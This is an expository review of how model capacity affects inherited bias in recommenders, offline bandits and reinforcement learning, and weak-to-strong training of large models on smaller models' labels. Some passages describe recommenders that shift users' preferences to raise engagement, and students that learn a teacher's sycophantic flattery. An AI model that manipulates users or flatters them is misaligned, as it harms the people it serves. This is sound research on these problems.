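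Lin and colleagues also proved that the first layer must resemble popularity if popularity follows a power law, meaning that the *g*-th most popular item has a number of interactions proportional to *g*^(−α). For α above 2, the cosine similarity is at least

√[(2 − ζ(α)) / ζ(2α)],

where ζ(α) is the sum 1 + 1/2^α + 1/3^α + …. At α = 3 this guarantees a similarity of about 0.89, and the guarantee approaches 1 as popularity becomes more concentrated. Lyubinin (2025), in *Popularity Bias Alignment Estimates*, extended the theorem to other distributions and found that the match need not be strong when popularity departs from a power law. The explanation is therefore safest for logs in which a few items dominate.

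The best evidence that the first layer causes the bias is an experiment by Lin and colleagues. They penalized the largest singular value during training, which weakens this popularity layer without changing the model's dimension. Popular items then made up a smaller share of recommendations. On MovieLens, a measure of ranking accuracy rose from 0.357 to 0.386 on an ordinary test and from 0.149 to 0.175 on a test that represented all items equally. Too strong a penalty reduced accuracy, which they attribute to losing useful information about an item's quality that popularity provides.

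### A better fit to the log can preserve old exposure

Extra dimensions correct popularity bias by fitting the log more closely, which is an improvement only if the log reflects what users like. Suppose the third listener in the example never played the niche song because the old recommender never offered it. The two-dimensional model no longer amplifies popularity bias, but it still reproduces the old recommender's choice, because it fits the resulting zero in the log exactly, as if the listener had rejected the song.

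The short-video company Kuaishou encountered this problem with OneRec, a recommender that generates suggestions the way a language model generates text. According to the *OneRec Technical Report* (2025), pretraining only teaches the model which videos the previous recommender showed, so the model cannot outperform that system. The company trained four versions with between 15 million and 2.6 billion parameters, and the larger ones had lower loss. Loss here measures how well a model predicts videos that the old system showed, so the larger models may have copied that system's choices more closely. The result does not show whether they favored popular videos more or less than the smaller ones did.

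Kuaishou addressed this by adding reinforcement learning on videos that the model itself proposes, which lets it go beyond the items in its log. However, the reward model also learned from users' recorded reactions.

*Session-based Recommender Systems* (2025) tested more directly for inherited exposure by measuring the overlap between a model's recommendations and those in its training data. The model's recommendations closely followed the historical pattern. Repeating the test across several model sizes would show whether greater capacity strengthens this effect.

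### Popularity bias in larger generative recommenders

Generative recommenders like OneRec have far more capacity than matrix factorization. They generate a short code for the next item, one token at a time, rather than giving each item a single score. *Echoes in Filter Bubble* (Yin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest comparison of sizes. Its experiments trained a recommender called LC-Rec on Amazon data using four language models from the Qwen3 family. The paper defines popular items as the top 20%, and a hit as a case where the item the user chose next was among the ten recommendations.

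| Parameters | Average popularity of recommended items | Hit rate, all items | Hit rate, less popular items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 404 | 9.8% | 0.21% |
| 1.7 billion | 386 | 10.3% | 0.33% |
| 4 billion | 301 | 11.1% | 0.74% |
| 8 billion | 269 | 11.7% | 0.92% |

Yin and colleagues correctly conclude that scale alone does not remove popularity bias, since the largest model still rarely found the less popular items that users chose. But the bias weakened with each increase in model size, and the average popularity of recommendations fell by a third from the smallest model to the largest. Greater capacity also reduces popularity bias in matrix factorization.

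The trend was less regular with existing methods for reducing the bias. With two such methods, average popularity fell as model size increased to 4 billion parameters, then rose at 8 billion, in one case from 264 to 286. The underlying language models also differ in more than size, because the small Qwen3 models learned from the larger ones.

They attribute the remaining bias to how these models generate item codes. The tokens in obscure items' codes are rarely the right answer during training, so most updates lower their probabilities. Whenever the choice of next token is between a popular item and an obscure one, the model overestimates the popular item's odds, relative to the log, by some factor γ. These factors multiply across tokens. If γ is 1.5 and three of an obscure item's tokens involve such a choice, the model underestimates its chances relative to a popular item by a factor of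 about 3.4.

However, a model that minimized its training loss perfectly would match the probabilities in the log, so γ would equal 1. A value above 1 therefore indicates an incomplete fit, which would help explain why larger models do better. Even with a perfect fit, a recommender that always shows its ten most likely items can overrepresent popular ones, for the same reason that the classifier in the last section labeled every ambiguous photograph "nurse".

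Gains from size can also depend on the task. *Towards Generalizable and Efficient Large-Scale Generative Recommenders* (2026) reports that as a commercial model was scaled to a billion parameters, its performance on different recommendation tasks improved at different rates and seemed to have different ceilings. A language model may also favor popular things before it is trained on any recommender's log. *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026) tested Qwen2.5 models from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions and found that accuracy improved with size, but the preference for popular options did not shrink. A recommender built on such a model could inherit popularity bias from both the language model and the log, and fitting the log more closely would address only the bias from the log.

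### When recommendations change users' preferences

Besides distorting the log, recommendations may change users' tastes. Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019), in *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, simulated a user whose interest in an item typically grows after a click and fades when the user ignores it. They compared five ways of choosing which items to show. The recommender that drove the user's interests to extremes fastest selected items by how quickly they would change those interests. A recommender with perfect knowledge of the user's current interests came second, followed by two methods that had to learn them by trial and error. Random recommendations were the slowest.

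A larger model that predicts current interests better could show a less distorted selection today and still narrow the user's interests sooner. The simulation by Jiang and colleagues supports this only indirectly, because it varied the accuracy of the recommender's knowledge rather than model size.

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) compared two training objectives on simulated users, who became more predictable, and therefore easier to engage, when their preferences moved toward certain areas. One recommender maximized engagement with the next choice, while the other used reinforcement learning to maximize engagement over time. The second recommender pushed most users toward the same preferences and achieved a higher engagement score, 7.49 against 5.71. Judged by the users' original preferences, however, the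 same choices scored −0.08 for the long-term recommender and 1.99 for the short-term one.

Carroll and colleagues produced this behavior using a log alone. They trained a model of the users on 7,500 recorded sequences of recommendations and choices, then trained a long-term recommender against that model instead of the simulated users themselves. The recommender's choices scored 6.40 for engagement and −1.24 by the users' original preferences. By the preferences that users would have developed under random recommendations, the choices scored −1.83, but the user model estimated 1.48, badly underestimating the harm. The user model still ranked the recommenders in the right order, and training with a penalty for shifting preferences raised the true score from −1.83 to 4.43.

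These simulations build in an incentive to shift preferences, and Carroll and colleagues caution that real recommenders may not always have one. They compare objectives and do not vary model size. A test of capacity would need to vary the capacity of the recommender and the user model separately, because a larger user model could make harmful shifts easier to detect but also easier for a recommender to exploit. It would also need a record of users' earlier preferences. Once a recommender has shifted what people like, the next log contains sincere choices of the items it promoted, and a model that reproduces those choices perfectly will show no amplification.

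## Learning a policy from logged actions and rewards

A log of clicks over-represents whatever the old recommender showed most often. If the log also records the probability of each choice the recommender made, a developer can correct for this by giving extra weight to the choices it rarely made. Brandfonbrener, Whitney and colleagues (2021), in *Offline Contextual Bandits with Overparameterized Models*, showed that this correction can fail in large models, because a model that can fit every record separately may end up copying the old recommender despite the weights.

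### The offline contextual bandit

Researchers call this setting an offline contextual bandit. Each record in the log has a context *x* (what the system knew at the time), the action *a* the system took, the reward *r* that followed, and the propensity *p*, the probability that the logging policy would choose that action in that context. As in all bandit feedback, the log lacks the rewards that the other actions would have earned. "Offline" means that the developer has only the log and cannot try new actions during training.

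Suppose a film site recommends one film per visit, either a current hit or a film picked for that viewer. The reward is the share of the film that the viewer watches. Assume this is always 0.2 for a hit and 0.9 for a personal pick. The best policy then recommends the personal pick every time.

*Counterfactual Risk Minimization* describes two ways to learn from such a log. A value-based method trains a model to predict the reward of each action, usually by minimizing the squared difference between predicted and logged rewards, and then takes the action with the highest prediction. A policy-based method skips the predictions and adjusts the policy itself to raise an estimate of its average reward. The standard estimate uses inverse-propensity weighting:

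V̂(π) = (1/*N*) × Σ *r*ᵢ × π(*a*ᵢ | *x*ᵢ) / *p*ᵢ

Here *N* is the number of records, and π(*a*ᵢ | *x*ᵢ) is the probability that the new policy gives to the logged action in record *i*. Dividing by *p* gives more weight to actions the logging policy rarely chose, so an action it chose 20% of the time counts five times. The estimate is right on average for any policy fixed in advance. This guarantee does not apply to a trained policy, because training uses the same log to choose it.

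### How a flexible model copies the log

Suppose first that the old system recommended hits and personal picks equally often, so every *p* is 0.5. A record of a hit then adds 0.2 × π(hit) / 0.5, or 0.4 × π(hit), to the sum. A record of a personal pick adds 0.9 × π(pick) / 0.5, or 1.8 × π(pick).

A model that can fit every record maximizes each of these terms separately. On a visit where the old system recommended a hit, the only term is 0.4 × π(hit), which is largest when the model recommends the hit with certainty. The personal pick would have earned more, but the objective has no term for it on that visit. The larger terms from other visits don't change this, because the model can maximize all the terms at once. It therefore copies the logged recommendation on every visit.

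Subtracting a baseline from every reward can stop the copying. With a baseline of 0.5, a record of a hit adds (0.2 − 0.5) × π(hit) / 0.5, which equals −0.6 × π(hit). This term is largest when π(hit) is zero, so the model switches to the personal pick. Records of personal picks still add a positive term, 0.8 × π(pick), so the model keeps recommending those picks.

If the old system recommended hits on 80% of visits, the terms without a baseline are 0.25 × π(hit) and 4.5 × π(pick). The weighting makes a record of a personal pick count 18 times as much as a record of a hit, but both terms are positive, so a flexible model still copies both. It recommends hits on 80% of the logged visits, the same share as in the log, so amplification is zero.

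This copies individual records, which leaves the overall mix unchanged, as with the nearest-neighbor image classifier. Sharpening would instead mean recommending the hit on every visit.

### How a small policy class averages over contexts

A smaller model may be unable to treat each visit separately. In the extreme case, it has to follow one rule for all visits. Suppose the log has 1,000 visits, 800 with hits and 200 with personal picks. The inverse-propensity estimate then compares with the true average reward on those visits as follows:

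| Policy | Estimated reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| Always recommend the hit | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Always recommend the personal pick | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Copy the log on each visit | 1.10 | 0.34 |

The small model can represent only the first two policies or a fixed mixture of them, and the estimate ranks them correctly. The weights work as intended here because putting more weight on hits for one visit means putting more weight on hits for every visit. The large model can also represent the third policy, whose estimated reward is higher than that of any film on the site.

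The small model recommends hits 0% of the time and the large one 80%, so the capacity effect is +80 percentage points. The large model only reproduces the logged behavior, which the small model removes, so neither amplifies it.

For a class containing |Π| policies, Brandfonbrener and colleagues show that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the reward lost because the log shows only one action per context is at most

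(2Δ / τ) × √[ln(2|Π| / δ) / (2*N*)],

where Δ is the range of possible rewards and τ is the lowest probability with which the logging policy chooses any action. For a fixed class, the limit shrinks as the log grows. But a model that can choose freely between two actions at each of *N* different contexts has 2^*N* policies available. The logarithm then grows in step with *N*, so the limit stays about the same however long the log is.

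A policy class can also be too small. If some viewers prefer hits, a single rule for everyone serves them badly. The site needs enough capacity to tell kinds of viewers apart while still learning from many visits by each kind. Repeated contexts help for the same reason. If the same context appears once with each film, even a flexible model must trade off 0.25 × π(hit) against 4.5 × π(pick), and it chooses the personal pick.

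### Action-stability and bandit error

Brandfonbrener and colleagues attribute the copying to a lack of what they call action-stability. An objective is action-stable in a given context if the same prediction is optimal whichever action was logged. Predicting rewards is action-stable because the prediction "0.2 for the hit, 0.9 for the personal pick" fits perfectly whichever film the old system recommended. Inverse-propensity weighting without a baseline is not action-stable here, because the optimal recommendation changes with the logged film.

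They proved that a policy-based objective of this kind is action-stable only if exactly one action has a positive term. The baseline must therefore fall between the best action's reward and all the others, which one constant may not do in every context. Suppose that on relaxed evenings viewers watch 90% of a personal pick and 60% of a hit. With a baseline of 0.5, both terms are positive and the model again copies the old system. If busy viewers watch only 40% and 10%, both terms are negative, and the model recommends whichever film the old system did not. Finding the right baseline for each context is in general as hard as predicting the rewards, which policy-based methods are meant to avoid.

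The same paper divides a policy's regret, its shortfall from the best possible average reward, into three parts. Approximation error arises when the model class contains no ideal policy. Estimation error comes from limited or noisy data, even when every action's reward is visible. Bandit error is the further loss from seeing only the logged action's reward. It can be negative when the logging policy is nearly optimal and the rewards are very noisy, because copying that policy's actions can then work better than learning from the rewards.

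With two actions and a model that can fit every record, the average regret on the logged contexts is at least

τ × average of [*p*ᵤ(*x*) × Δᵣ(*x*)],

where *p*ᵤ(*x*) is the probability that the objective is unstable in context *x*, and Δᵣ(*x*) is the difference between the two actions' expected rewards. When the film site's log is evenly split, this gives 0.5 × 1 × 0.7 = 0.35, which is exactly the cost of copying. When the log favors hits 80% of the time, the bound is only 0.14, while copying costs 0.56. The bound allows for the possibility that the log favors the better action, in which case copying would indeed cost 0.14.

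This result concerns contexts in the log. For new contexts, Brandfonbrener and colleagues proved that a nearest-neighbor policy can still lose half the difference between the two rewards, even with unlimited data. They conjectured that similar results hold for neural networks but could not prove it.

Value-based learning has a more reassuring guarantee. Its regret is at most 2/√τ times the root-mean-square error of the predicted rewards. If τ is 0.2 and this error is 0.05, the regret is at most about 0.22. A large model that predicts rewards well on new cases therefore yields a good policy.

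### Tests with neural networks

Brandfonbrener and colleagues first tested this on artificial data. Each context was a list of ten random numbers, and the reward for each of two actions was a weighted sum of those numbers plus noise. The logging policy chose actions at random. The networks had one hidden layer of width 512, so they had over 6,000 parameters but only 100 training points.

In one experiment, 20 networks were trained with each method on the same contexts and rewards, but with a new set of logged actions each time. Although the best policy was always the same, the policy-based networks learned widely different policies, while the value-based networks learned similar ones. In a second experiment with 50 new datasets, policy-based learning had substantial bandit error and value-based learning had almost none.

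The next test used CIFAR-10, which is like CIFAR-100 but has ten classes. The action was choosing a label, and the reward was 1 if the label was correct and 0 otherwise. The researchers trained ResNet-18, an 18-layer residual network, on one log with random labels and another from a hand-designed logging policy.

The two baselines differ only in sign. Subtracting −0.1 makes the rewards 1.1 and 0.1, so a flexible network can improve its training objective by copying wrong labels. Subtracting 0.1 makes them 0.9 and −0.1, so only the correct label has a positive term. The −0.1 baseline led to much larger bandit error. The 0.1 baseline did about as well as value-based learning on the hand-designed log, but worse on the random one. Each result comes from a single run.

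Neither test varied network size, so they show that the choice of objective matters in large models but don't measure the effect of capacity. The CIFAR-10 learning curves provide one hint about that effect. The unstable version overfitted as training continued, and the researchers suggest that stopping early, which limits effective capacity, could have helped somewhat.

Their analysis assumes that the log contains the correct propensities and that the old system gave every action at least some minimum probability in every context. They warn that policy-based learning may do better than value-based learning if coverage is incomplete, if something outside the log influenced both actions and rewards, if actions vary continuously, or if the models are small and unable to represent the true rewards.

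### Propensity overfitting

Swaminathan and Joachims (2015), in *The Self-Normalized Estimator for Counterfactual Learning*, earlier described a related problem called propensity overfitting, in which a model raises its estimated reward by exploiting the importance weights. In their example, restated in terms of rewards, a system chooses one of *k* outputs for each input. The right output earns 2, any other earns 1, and the logging policy chooses at random. If no input appears twice, a policy that repeats every logged choice has an estimated reward of at least *k*. With 1,000 outputs, the estimate is at least 1,000, although no policy can earn more than 2.

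Subtracting 2 from every reward leaves the task unchanged but reverses the direction of the overfitting. The right output now earns 0 and any other earns −1. A policy that avoids every logged output gets an estimated reward of 0, the same as a perfect policy. So whether a flexible model copies the old system or avoids its choices can depend on where the developer sets zero on the reward scale.

Swaminathan and Joachims detect the problem by checking whether the weights π(*a*ᵢ | *x*ᵢ) / *p*ᵢ average about 1, as they should. On the film site's 1,000 visits, always recommending the personal pick gives an average weight of 1, while copying the log gives 2. Their remedy, self-normalization, divides the estimated reward by this average. The estimate for copying falls from 1.10 to 0.55, below the 0.90 for personal picks, so the best policy now has the highest estimate.

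One of the datasets used to test self-normalization was TMC, in which each item can have several labels. The ordinary method had an average weight of 2.80 when the reward scale favored copying and almost zero when it favored avoidance. In the second case, it got an average of 17.3 of the 22 labels wrong, much worse than random guessing. The self-normalized version got about 2.1 wrong on either scale, compared with 3.4 for the logging policy. The models were linear but had about 670,000 parameters, so a model does not have to be a deep network to overfit in this way.

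*Additive Control Variates Dominate Self-Normalisation* (2026) describes self-normalization as a standard tool for evaluating new policies from old logs. But self-normalization does not generally make training action-stable. Brandfonbrener and colleagues examined a later method whose constant baseline was motivated by self-normalization. Its developers had tested it only on classification tasks with rewards of 0 and 1, where any baseline between 0 and 1 works.

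Action-instability also differs from the better-known problem that rare actions get huge weights and make the estimate erratic. When a model fits every record, only the sign of each term matters, so the size of the weights has no effect. Logging actions more evenly reduces the extreme weights, but it can make instability worse by providing more records of bad actions to copy.

### When the log leaves actions out

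No weighting can make up for actions missing from the log, such as documentaries that the film site never recommended. A value-based model must extrapolate to predict the value of these actions, and choosing the action with the highest predicted value favors actions that the model overestimates.

A common response is pessimism, which means judging actions by a cautious estimate of their reward. If the estimated reward is 0.7 for one film, based on 10,000 records, and 0.9 for another, based on two, a pessimistic policy will probably choose the first. In *Offline Neural Contextual Bandits*, Nguyen-Tang, Gupta and colleagues (2021) used a wide neural network to predict rewards and subtracted a penalty that grows with uncertainty. They proved that the log then needs to cover only the actions of a good policy. The drawback is that pessimism preserves some of the old system's behavior, because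 the rewards of actions that system seldom took remain uncertain.

Imitation can have the same effect. Arnal, Narozniak and colleagues (2025), in *Asymmetric REINFORCE for off-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, studied a simple way to train language models on responses from another model. Training makes each logged response more or less likely in proportion to its reward minus a baseline *V*, with no correction for propensities. If the film site pools all its visits, so that the model learns one shared rule from a log with 80% hits, their formula gives these results:

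| Baseline *V* | Hits recommended after training |
|---|---|
| −1 | 72% |
| 0 | 47% |
| 0.1 | 33% |
| 0.2 | 0% |

A very low baseline makes every response look good, so the method becomes plain imitation and the share approaches 80%. A baseline of 0 weights imitation by reward. *Off-Policy Learning in Large Action Spaces* (2025) recommends a related approach when there are so many possible actions that the usual estimates are hard to optimize. Raising the baseline reduces the influence of the old system's preference.

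Arnal and colleagues proved that once the baseline *V* reaches the logging policy's average reward, the new policy abruptly narrows, usually to a single response. With thousands of possible responses, that one could be common and fairly good but not the best. Below that point, the new policy earns at least as much reward as the logging policy and keeps a wider range of responses. Tests on the language models Llama 8B and Qwen 3B also favored a low baseline.

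Negative terms can also cause trouble. When there are only two films, making one less likely makes the other more likely, but a language model can shift the probability to any of countless other responses. In *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025), Llama 3 8B's accuracy on school mathematics problems fell sharply when it learned from another policy's answers without special handling of the bad ones. A baseline that stops copying in the film example could therefore damage a language model.

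Cao, Yuan and Xie (2026), in *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient*, explain why a lower baseline helps when coverage is incomplete. They analyze a version of the method that also penalizes distance from a reference model. Lowering the baseline by δ adds δ times the ordinary training signal for imitating the logged responses, and they prove that this acts as a form of pessimism. The log then has to cover only a good policy, as in the method of Nguyen-Tang and colleagues. In Cao, Yuan and Xie's theorem, δ is proportional to 1/√*n*, where *n* is the number of prompts, so the added imitation signal gets weaker as the log gets longer.

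It is unclear how closely a large language model would follow the film example, where a flexible model treats every visit separately. Arnal and colleagues note that if each prompt were a separate problem, a language model would see only a few responses to it and could learn almost nothing. In practice, training on one prompt affects the answers to similar ones, so a large model still averages over related contexts to some extent. Comparing models of different sizes trained on the same log would show whether this averaging weakens as capacity grows.

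### Larger networks in offline reinforcement learning

Offline reinforcement learning extends the bandit to sequences, in which each action changes the next context. For instance, a robot that drops a cube has to pick it up before stacking it. The value of an action therefore includes the rewards that follow.

When a model is trained to imitate existing policies, extra capacity brings its performance closer to theirs, up to a point. Kulak (2026), in *Towards Scalable Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning with Large Decision Models*, trained single networks to imitate specialist policies in about 3,000 environments, including robotics, trading and video games. The share of environments in which a network reached at least 80% of the specialist's score rose substantially from 32 million to 308 million parameters. It changed little between 308 million and 736 million, although the largest network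 trained on smaller batches. The 308-million-parameter network matched the specialists in about 1,000 environments. These scores measure success at the task, so a network could match a specialist's score while choosing different actions.

A larger network trained to maximize reward can outperform the behavior in its log. The survey *Scaling DRL for Decision Making* (2025) describes work by Kumar and colleagues on offline Q-learning, which estimates the long-term value of each action. Performance improved with both network size and the amount of data. With networks of up to 80 million parameters, their system played Atari games better than the players in its log, who averaged 51% of human performance. Here, greater capacity helped the new policy move away from the logged players' weaknesses.

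Larger networks have helped less on harder tasks. Park, Frans and colleagues (2025), in *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*, trained simulated robots on up to a billion recorded steps. The logs came from scripts that moved cubes, pressed buttons or wandered through mazes at random, so copying them would not solve the test tasks. Networks up to 35 times larger, with as many as 591 million parameters, did somewhat better on some tasks. In other cases performance leveled off or got worse, and no size mastered the hardest task, moving eight cubes. *1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL* (2025) similarly found that depth brought large gains when an agent could collect new experience but little benefit when it learned only from logged data, where four-layer networks often did best.

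Park and colleagues attribute this to the number of steps in a task. Q-learning estimates the value of each step partly from its estimate for the next one, so errors build up along the sequence. They demonstrated this with a simulated combination lock, where one wrong choice sends the agent back to the start. As the combination grew from 256 to 4,096 steps, a method that updated its estimates using one step at a time deteriorated faster than one that used 64. On the robot tasks, shortening the effective sequence worked much better than enlarging the network.

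*Is Value Learning Really the Main Bottleneck in Offline RL?* (2024) found that performance often depended less on how well a network estimated values than on how the method turned those estimates into a policy and how well that policy handled unfamiliar situations. Many of these methods keep the new policy near the logged actions, so a larger network may stay close to them because the training objective requires it.

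A large network can also inherit errors from a smaller one that supplies its training targets. *Compute-Optimal Scaling for Value-Based Deep RL* (2025) tested this by training a second network only to match the value estimates of the first, in agents that were still collecting experience. A second network of any size had high error on new data when the first was small, but even a second network smaller than the first could match its estimates well when the first was large.

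## Large models trained on the labels of smaller ones

A network trained on a smaller network's labels can inherit the smaller one's errors. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* by training large language models on labels from much smaller ones. They wanted to know how people could supervise AI systems more capable than themselves, so they used the small model to represent the people. The experiment is also useful for studying inheritance, because the small model's labels form a log whose errors researchers can count. The large model usually outperformed the small one, a result they called weak-to-strong generalization.

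### Performance gap recovered

Burns and colleagues first fine-tuned a small model on correct labels and had it label new examples. They then fine-tuned a larger model on those labels. For comparison, they fine-tuned another copy of the larger model on correct labels, and its accuracy served as a ceiling. The performance gap recovered (PGR) is the share of the distance from teacher to ceiling that the student covers:

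PGR = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

If the teacher is right 60% of the time, the ceiling is 80% and the student reaches 70%, the student has gained 10 of a possible 20 points, so its PGR is 50%. A student that only matches its teacher has a PGR of zero.

All the language models belonged to the GPT-4 family and shared a general design and a pretraining dataset, so they are easier to compare than most commercial models. The largest used about ten million times as much pretraining compute as the smallest. The tasks were answering 22 sets of yes-or-no language questions, finding the best first move in chess puzzles, and predicting which of two replies people preferred (reward modeling for ChatGPT).

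| Task | Gap recovered | As the student grew |
|---|---|---|
| Language questions | Over 20% even with very weak teachers, often over 50% for the largest students | Rose |
| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the smallest teachers, sometimes over 40% when teacher and student were close in size | Fell |
| Reward modeling | Usually about 10%, almost never over 20% | Stayed low |

PGR can fall even when larger students do better. In a side experiment on photographs, two students learned from AlexNet, an old image classifier with 56.6% accuracy. The weaker student reached 60.7%, close to its ceiling of 63.7%, and recovered 58% of the gap. The stronger one reached 64.2% but had a ceiling of 74.9%, so it recovered only 42%. PGR also becomes erratic when the teacher is nearly as good as the ceiling, because the formula divides by the small gap between them. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (Le, Cao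 and colleagues, 2026) reports a PGR of 1,537.5% for one reward model.

### Agreement with the teacher's errors

A student can be more accurate than its teacher and still copy many of its errors. Burns and colleagues therefore measured agreement, the share of test questions on which the two models give the same answer. Suppose a teacher answers 600 of 1,000 yes-or-no questions correctly. A student that gets 540 of those right, and 160 of the other 400, has an accuracy of 70%. It agrees with the teacher on 780 questions, including 240 that both got wrong. If agreement is higher than the teacher's accuracy, the two models must share some errors. After ordinary fine-tuning, agreement was often that high.

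Larger students, however, agreed with the teacher's errors less than smaller students did, even though they had more capacity to copy the errors and were trained without early stopping. The capacity effect on copied errors was therefore negative. Burns and colleagues suggest that a pretrained model may have difficulty fitting another model's errors from limited fine-tuning data. A large language model has often learned the right answer before it is trained on the teacher's, whereas the flexible model in the film example had only the log to learn from.

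Training on the teacher's labels could erode this advantage. In reward modeling, when the student was much larger than the teacher, its accuracy often rose at first and then fell well before it had seen every example once. Since it had not seen examples repeatedly, it was probably learning regularities in the teacher's errors rather than memorizing individual labels. Stopping training when accuracy peaked would have raised PGR by about 5 percentage points in reward modeling and 15 on the language questions, but a developer would need correct labels to find that peak.

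These findings are compatible because a large student can start with mostly correct answers, drift toward the teacher's errors during training, and still finish with fewer of those errors than a small student. Burns and colleagues expect ordinary training on unlimited data to produce perfect imitation of the teacher and a PGR of zero. Large students may therefore copy fewer errors partly because they were trained on few labels, and a company's log of conversations can be far larger than these datasets.

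### Rewarding the student's own confidence

To discourage copying, Burns and colleagues added a confidence loss to the training objective, which rewards the student for being confident in its own predictions even when they contradict the teacher's labels. With the smallest teacher and the largest student, this raised median PGR on the language questions from about 25% to nearly 80%, mainly because the student repeated fewer of the teacher's errors.

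The confidence loss slightly reduced the accuracy of small students and helped little when teacher and student were close in size. It works only if the student's own predictions are good, which is doubtful for sycophancy. Yao and colleagues found that every base model they tested deferred to claims in the prompt, so rewarding such a model's confidence could strengthen that tendency.

For chess, using a chain of models, in which each one labeled data for a slightly larger one, worked better than training a large model directly on a small model's labels. The improvement was greatest for the largest student models. The same approach helped only a little on language questions and not at all in reward modeling.

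### Errors that are easy to imitate

In an appendix, Burns and colleagues tested whether the kind of error matters as well as the number. They trained simple classifiers on features that a language model extracted from science questions. The teacher used only some of the features and the student used all of them, so the student could imitate the teacher exactly. The student copied most of the teacher's errors and was barely more accurate than the teacher. When the researchers replaced those errors with the same number of random ones, the student became much more accurate than its labels. They then added random errors to the labels of a teacher that used 300 features. The student came close to that teacher's original accuracy, which suggests that it learned the teacher's own errors but not the random ones.

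The same student can remove one of its teacher's habits and amplify another. For example, suppose a teacher's answers are either flattering or candid, and a student always gives the answer it assigns the highest probability. A small student treats all questions alike, while a large one can detect when users are asking about their own writing.

| Teacher's flattery | Small student flatters | Large student flatters |
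|---|---|---|
| 30% of answers, at random | 0% | 0% |
| 70% of answers, at random | 100% | 100% |
| Every answer about the user's writing, which is 30% of all answers | 0% | 30% |

When a teacher flatters at random, the student always flatters if most of the teacher's answers are flattering and never does if only a minority are, for the same reason that the image classifier labeled every ambiguous photograph "nurse". When the teacher's flattery follows a rule, a student with enough capacity to learn the rule reproduces it. The last row shows a capacity effect of +30 percentage points for this rule-based flattery, although the student only matches the teacher's rate.

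The results on language questions were similar. Burns and colleagues made several sets of labels with the same accuracy but different errors, and the students' results varied widely. When all the wrong labels were on the longest prompts, students overfitted to those errors much faster than to a small model's real errors. When the errors were random, the students' accuracy often improved throughout training.

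In another test, the researchers made the teacher's labels trivial to imitate. They added a sentence to every prompt that gave the teacher's label as the writer's opinion and asked what the student thought, so the student could match its training labels just by agreeing. Average PGR fell from about 20% to 0.2%. With the confidence loss, it fell from about 80% to 4.6%, although a few tasks still improved. Because this training always rewarded agreement with an opinion in the prompt, it was also a direct way to teach sycophancy.

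### When disagreement guarantees an improvement

Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, proved that, under certain conditions, a student improves by at least the amount of its disagreement with the teacher:

student's error ≤ teacher's error − disagreement between student and teacher

The three terms are the average squared differences between the student and the truth, the teacher and the truth, and the student and the teacher. If the teacher's error is 0.30 and the student still differs from the teacher by 0.10 after training, the student's error is at most 0.20.

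The proof treats the functions the student could learn as a set of points. Training finds the point in this set closest to the teacher. The theorem assumes the truth also lies in the set and that the set is convex, meaning it contains the whole straight line between any two of its points. The lines from the student to the teacher and from the student to the truth then meet at a right angle or wider. By Pythagoras's theorem, the squared distance from teacher to truth is at least the sum of the other two squared distances, which gives the inequality. The set is convex when training adjusts only a network's last linear layer. Charikar and colleagues also proved a version for finite data and for students that can only approximate the truth, with extra error terms that shrink as the data grows and the approximation improves.

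Under the theorem, a student needs enough capacity to represent the truth, but if it can also match every label from the teacher, their disagreement and the guaranteed gain both fall to zero. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, made this precise for students whose predictions depend linearly on their training labels. In the simplest case, such a student inherits in full the errors it can represent and filters out the rest. In one of their examples, the teachers have an average squared error of 5 in each of two worlds. The student's error is 3 in one world and 6 in the other, depending on whether it can represent the teachers' largest error. Li and Cai also proved that unlabeled data, in any amount, cannot always reveal which case applies, so a developer may need some correct labels.

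Other mathematical work distinguishes scattered errors from systematic ones. *Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Ridge Regression* (2026) shows that if a teacher's error comes mostly from variance (chance differences between training samples), a suitable student's error can always fall faster than the teacher's as data and model size grow. *What Makes a Strong Model?* (2026) finds that students copy the teacher's error one-to-one in the patterns they learn and suppress its noise elsewhere. Xu, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition*, dropped the convexity condition. In their analysis, students do better when they approximate the average of the predictions the teacher might have made, and a larger student can approximate it more closely. Averaging cancels errors that vary between those predictions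 but would preserve a habit common to all of them.

The gain may also have sources other than size. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) notes that some earlier theories relied on stronger regularization or early stopping instead of extra capacity. In *Strong Teacher Not Needed?*, Lu and Liu (2026) pretrained a 1.7-billion-parameter model partly on the predictions of a teacher with the same size and amount of training, differing only in its random seed. The student's accuracy on standard tests was 1.5% higher than that of a model trained on text alone. A 0.7-billion-parameter teacher with less training raised accuracy by 1.3%, but its predictions made up only 20% of the training objective, and real text made up the rest.

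### Teachers with a systematic bias

*Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (Liu, Dong and Lei, 2025) is the closest test of a systematic habit. It studies teachers trained on data in which one group is rare, such as birds photographed against backgrounds that conflict with their species. In the paper's linear model, the result depends on the rare group's share of the teacher's training data and of the new examples the teacher labels for the student. The student outperforms the teacher given enough labels if the two shares are equal, but can fail to do so even with unlimited labels if they differ.

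Suppose the minority makes up 5% of the teacher's training data, and the test set is balanced. In the simplest case, where teacher and student represent the groups in unrelated ways, the part of the teacher's error caused by the imbalance is proportional to (0.50 − 0.05)², or about 0.20. For the student, this part is proportional to the squared difference between the minority's share of the teacher's training data and its share of the newly labeled data. It is zero if the minority also makes up 5% of the new data. If the new data is balanced, it is about 0.20 again, and the student loses this advantage over its teacher.

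Results on four image datasets matched this prediction. When the teacher had learned from imbalanced data, the student's average gain shrank as the newly labeled images became more balanced. A developer who collects a fairer set of prompts but has an old, biased model answer them may therefore get less improvement than expected. Retraining the student on the examples it was most confident about, using a loss that tolerates wrong labels, improved accuracy in 67 of 70 comparisons. The students were more accurate than their teachers, but the models differed in design as well as size, so the experiments do not isolate the effect of capacity.

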